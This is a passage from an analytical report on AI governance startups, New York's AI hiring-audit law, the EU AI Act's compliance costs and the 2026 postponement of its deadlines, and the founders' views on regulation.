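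Holistic AI is one of the main auditors. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Holistic AI had produced a fifth of the reports, the same share as DCI Consulting Group. It audited tools from Bryq and Paradox, for example. In 2023, Koshiyama and three co-authors had already criticised the law's metrics and proposed alternatives that take better account of the cut-off scores employers use.

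*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of the law. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another can use without one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

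The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. One explanation is that employers hide bad results. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Employers have good reason to withhold a low ratio, since it could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues also found that Holistic AI's audit of the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios by race.

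In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

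Better enforcement would help with missing audits, but not with poor ones. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the students' finding of nine ratios out of 386 than it appears, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. More worryingly, 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios for which the researchers could calculate a range might be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

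Some audits had little connection to real hiring. Auditors may use test data when there isn't enough historical data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. An employer may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if it contributed little or none of that data. One auditor declared that tools "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

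Auditors have admitted some of these problems themselves. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing firm Eticas, built software for New York's audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they warn other cities about the law's metrics and the reliability of its data. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points to a more basic gap in the law, which leaves auditors to decide how they access the system, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

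The EU AI Act puts the main duty to test on the provider, which has the model and usually the data. This avoids one of New York's mistakes, which was to put that duty on employers. But the Act is weaker on disclosure. New York employers had to publish their audits, so researchers could find the faults in them, whereas under the Act a provider's test reports go into technical documentation that the public doesn't see.

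The methods can also be wrong for the job. In *Risky Analysis* (2023), the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, reviewed AI governance tools from governments and international organisations. It warned that some of them recommended using SHAP, or applying the four-fifths rule outside its original setting, without good evidence that either works. The review didn't test the four companies' products, but the warning applies to any product that uses the same methods. European discrimination law has no four-fifths threshold, so passing a four-fifths test would give a European employer little protection in court.

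## What the founders say about AI risk and regulation

The founders of these companies argue publicly about which AI risks matter and how the EU should regulate them. Meeri Haataja of Saidot has written papers on the AI Act, and Kevin Schawinski of Modulos and Ryan Donnelly of Enzai have spoken under their own names. Modulos and Enzai also publish unsigned posts for customers, which may not reflect what a founder believes.

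### Which risks matter

Donnelly spoke to the Royal Academy of Engineering shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The summit was about frontier AI, the most advanced models of the time, and he worried that this focus would distract from older systems that were already doing damage. He gave the example of banks' anti-fraud software, which can close customers' accounts at random and cut them off from their money if a bank rushes it into use. Donnelly said this was "completely avoidable" with existing methods. He wanted the summit to produce a plan for today's risks and to discuss how to get organisations to adopt quality management systems.

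He thought people understood the direct risks of generative AI, such as illegal images, reasonably well. He worried more about the indirect ones. Nobody knew, for example, what would happen if AI-generated content filled the internet and new models learned from it.

In *Saidot CEO Meeri Haataja*, a 2024 episode of the podcast How AI Happens, Haataja said that "use and use-context-related risks are the major source of risks." She also thought that risks from suppliers were "way bigger" with generative AI. The CV-screening company would face supplier risk if it rented a language model from a large developer. The developer could update the model and change the rankings, and the company might not find out why.

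In October 2024, Saidot sent six-fingered gloves to Sam Altman, Ursula von der Leyen and other well-known people as a joke about the mistakes AI makes. Saidot used the campaign to warn of bias, copyright infringement and false information, according to Nordic Startup News' *The Slush Chronicles*.

Maarten Stolk of Deeploy stresses the risk of opaque decisions that nobody takes responsibility for. Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama of Holistic AI have written mostly about auditing and bias. Readers can infer little about what Philipp Adamidis of QuantPi or Julian Riebartsch of Calvin Risk personally fears from their companies' products.

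Donnelly doesn't mention catastrophes or a loss of human control over AI in the interview. Haataja and Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, don't mention them in their two long papers on the Act either. They do mention human survival in the second paper, but in a passage about sustainability and human rights. The founders probably leave these risks out because most of their customers are organisations that use AI, such as banks, and not laboratories that build the most powerful models.

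In the second paper, *The European Parliament's AI Regulation* (2023), Haataja and Bryson argue that the risks of a general-purpose model depend on its application. This is true of a model that ranks job applicants, but less convincing for one that can find ways to break into computer systems, because anyone who obtains the model gets that ability, and no customer's internal policy can remove it. The Act partly reflects this by presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, however it is used. Haataja and Bryson also looked beyond use, welcoming a proposal to require developers of such models to evaluate and document them.

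### What compliance costs

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson describe as a high-profile US lobbyist.

Haataja and Bryson replied the same year in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*. They said the report had confused the Commission's impact assessment with the study behind it, although the two did not always count the same costs. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, made the more serious objection that Mueller seemed to have applied the cost of compliance to all AI systems, although the study assumed that only 10% would be high-risk. Correcting this alone would reduce the estimate from €31 billion to about €3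 billion.

For a single organisation, Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, give these figures from the impact assessment:

| Who pays | What for | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Meeting the requirements for one system | €6,000–7,000 |
| Provider | Assessing its own compliance | €0 |
| Provider | Outside assessment, where required | €3,000–7,500 |
| Deployer | Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year |

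The typical AI project in these estimates costs €170,000. Haataja and Bryson put the first item, €6,000–7,000, at 4–5% of that, but it is 3.5–4.1%. They found most of the estimates reasonable and in line with their own experience, but warned that costs could become disproportionate if the EU required outside assessment for many more systems.

The CV-screening company would pay only for the first item, because it assesses itself. An employer that used the tool for five years would spend €25,000–40,000 on oversight, several times what the provider spent on compliance.

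The table leaves out the cost of setting up a quality management system, which CEPS put at €193,000–330,000, more than the whole €170,000 project. Only a firm without any such system would pay the full amount, but that may well include a small startup with one product. All of these estimates are based on the 2021 draft of the Act, and the Digital Omnibus has since eased the quality management duty for smaller firms, so they are only a rough guide to current costs.

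### How Haataja and Bryson wanted to change the Act

Haataja and Bryson liked the Commission's draft of the AI Act and suggested eight improvements in 2022. They wanted the law to define AI by what it does, because a definition based on techniques would tempt companies to use obscure techniques the law didn't mention. They called the demand for data "free of bias" implausible and preferred a duty to document reasonable efforts. The final Act's softer wording is closer to what they wanted. They also objected to letting member states exempt public authorities from fines, since many of the riskiest uses are in the public sector.

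Haataja and Bryson spent much of the 2022 paper defending the draft against people who thought it was too demanding. They argued that good engineers need most of the required documentation anyway. They also had high hopes for the EU database of high-risk systems, where a journalist investigating a faulty system could look for similar ones.

Their second paper is more critical, because Parliament had added duties that they thought went too far. One would have required recruiters to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using an AI hiring tool. Haataja and Bryson replied that hiring can ruin lives with or without AI, and that a burden on software alone encourages companies to pretend their software isn't AI. They added that HR departments had told them AI helped them get around recruiters' biases, but this is weak evidence because no one would say so on the record.

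They objected most strongly to letting providers argue that a system on the high-risk list should be exempt because it was not risky enough. They thought this would give reluctant companies "wiggle room". The final Act still contains such an exemption.

They seem to have changed their minds about complaints. In 2022 they found it logical that individuals had no right to complain under the Act, because outsiders lack the information to judge a system. A year later they welcomed such a right and said they had long waited for it. Bryson still supports the law and, in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), calls the finished Act "rock-solid".

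### Other founders and Saidot's survey

Schawinski welcomed the Act without reservations when Parliament approved it in March 2024. In a press release from Modulos (2024), he praised its change from voluntary best practice to binding requirements and its emphasis on people's rights, and did not mention costs.

In late 2024, Veera Siivonen of Saidot told Nordic Startup News that small companies would probably struggle with compliance costs and that EU countries might not apply the rules consistently. But Siivonen didn't see the rules as a major threat to European competitiveness, and said Europe also lacked the resources to develop top models.

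Saidot also surveyed business leaders at companies that use AI. Data Centre Solutions' *EU AI Act seen as a positive move* (2024) reports that 62% felt positive about the Act. A third had no concerns, 31% thought it would favour large technology companies, 29% found it too confusing and 18% expected it to stifle innovation.

The article gives no sample size and doesn't explain how Saidot chose the respondents. It also advertises a Saidot product that helps companies understand the Act, so the company had a reason to look for both goodwill toward the Act and confusion about it. Some answers are hard to reconcile, since 61% did not know enough about the Act to begin preparing but 68% expected to comply within a year. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers. Respondents who knew so little about the Act can't have had a firm basis for liking it.

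### The case that the Act overregulates

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues the opposite in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Raposo thinks the Act demands so much of high-risk systems, and puts fundamental rights so far ahead of innovation, that Europe could regulate away its AI industry.

Most of Raposo's examples are about rules that are hard to apply. The same standards are supposed to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that suits one may be nearly meaningless for another. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once. Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision, protect participants from fines if they act in good faith, but not from liability for harm. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer on those terms.

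Raposo also thinks these rules may fail to protect anyone's rights, because authorities will apply them inconsistently and companies with money and lawyers will cope best. This is a good argument for clearer rules but a weaker one for less demanding rules. The article doesn't estimate compliance costs or show that the Act has driven companies away. Haataja and Bryson shared part of the concern and wanted clearer requirements in the Act for startups whose products suddenly reach millions of people.

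### The postponement of 2026

Parliament and the Council failed to agree on the Digital Omnibus on 28 April 2026, after about 12 hours of talks. The next day Schawinski (2026), in *EU AI Act Omnibus*, told companies not to count on a delay, because the August deadline was still the law. He gave a quick deal in May a probability of about 50%, a deal in the third quarter 25%, a split package 15% and a stalemate 10%. Although he thought the deadline would probably move, his advice that customers prepare for it was sensible, since most of the preparation would be useful under any of the four outcomes.

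On 7 May, the day of the deal, Modulos' unsigned post *EU AI Act Delayed* (2026) called the postponement "almost certainly the only delay you will get". According to the post, companies need 12 to 18 months to choose governance software, install it and train their staff, so anyone who started in early 2027 would miss the new deadline of December 2027. The post gives no source for this estimate, which favours Modulos because the company sells such software.

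After Parliament's vote in June, Modulos' *The EU AI Act Omnibus Deadlines Are Now Fixed* (2026) corrected several summaries that said providers would no longer have to register a listed system they judged not to be high-risk. The Commission had proposed this change, but lawmakers rejected it, so providers must still register these systems.

By the time it published in July, Modulos was certain that the dates would not move again, because only a new law could change them. But the old dates were also fixed in law, and the EU changed them about eight months after the Commission proposed the change. Modulos's better argument is that lawmakers would be embarrassed to use the same excuse twice. Even so, if important standards are still missing in late 2027, providers will ask for more time and may well get it.

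Enzai gave similar advice. In an unsigned post on the May deal, Enzai (2026) told organisations to plan for the new dates but keep working on their inventories, and to use the extra sixteen months to find all their AI, including agents and tools that employees use without approval. In July, Enzai's *EU AI Act delay is now law* (2026) again told customers to redirect their high-risk work rather than stop it. It also claims that, until the regulation was published, the sensible course had been to keep working towards August 2026, although in May Enzai had told organisations to plan for the new dates. The advice about inventories is still sound, because a company can't tell which of its systems are high-risk, or which chatbots need a notice, until it knows what it has.

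Modulos and Enzai mostly treated the delay as a planning problem. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, was more interested in who had caused it. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, written on the day of the proposal, Caroli (2025) argued that people blamed missing standards too much, because providers can comply without them. The Act can't work without national authorities to enforce it, Caroli argued, and member states had been slow to designate them. The Commission had cited both the missing standards and the slow designations as reasons for the delay. Caroli also warned that the proposed link between the deadline and the standards would give companies a reason to delay the standards further. The final law dropped that link.

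Technology companies wanted the delay to the AI Act. The lobby group CCIA, whose members include Apple, Amazon and Google, welcomed it and asked for bolder changes, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews that consumers would suffer. A biased model might deny someone a loan without that person ever knowing. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC also asked lawmakers to reconsider.

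The delay could also have effects after 2027. Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some sensitive systems might permanently escape the rules, because the Act doesn't apply retroactively. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the old calendar, it would have had to comply from the start. The exemption isn't permanent for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030, and most commercial software changes often, so it may lose the exemption too. But the exemption gives companies a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make a system fairer.

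### The founders' commercial interest

The founders earn more when companies take the Act seriously, and they also benefit from confusing rules. Raposo complains that the Act favours those who can pay for help, which is awkward for the companies that sell it.

Commercial interest can't fully explain the founders' views on regulation. Saidot and Modulos date from 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the Act. Haataja also opposed rules that would have been good for business, such as requiring every employer with an AI hiring tool to write a fundamental rights assessment. Many would have needed software for it, which Saidot could have sold them. But in a 2022 paper, she and Bryson recommended AI registers, which Saidot sells, and said that small firms would benefit more from compliance tools, which it also sells, than from occasional advice by authorities. Donnelly was more open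 about the connection, telling the Royal Academy of Engineering that measuring compliance was hard but was getting easier "with technologies like ours".

The companies reply that customers would need evidence even without the Act. Enzai writes that insurers now routinely ask whether a company keeps an AI inventory and classifies its risks, and that boards and customers make similar demands. Modulos writes that large buyers already require ISO/IEC 42001 from their suppliers. Neither company names an insurer or a buyer in its post. In 2022, before the Act became law, Haataja and Bryson cited new purchasing requirements for AI from the City of Amsterdam and the Australian telecoms company Telstra.

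But according to the same Modulos post, a "meaningful number" of enterprises had put off their AI Act work for nine months because they expected a delay. Companies under pressure from insurers and customers would have had less reason to wait. The legal deadline probably drives much more of the demand than the vendors suggest.

That makes weak enforcement a problem for them. Enzai admits that the Commission's AI Office and the national authorities are still building up their capacity. The EU's enforcement unit for frontier models has only 36 people, according to *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (Stan, 2026). National authorities mainly oversee hiring tools and credit models, so the unit's size is weak evidence of how well the rules for those will be enforced. But New York's poorly enforced law on hiring tools is a bad precedent. European companies may also decide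 that the risk of getting caught is too small to justify buying software.

Collibra, which sells software for managing company data, evidently still expects demand. It bought trail ML, a Munich startup that automates AI governance, in October 2026, more than two months after the postponement became law. The purchase is better evidence of a market than a vendor's blog post, because Collibra spent its own money. It also means more competition for the seven startups, since a bank that already manages its data with Collibra may prefer to buy its AI Act software there too.
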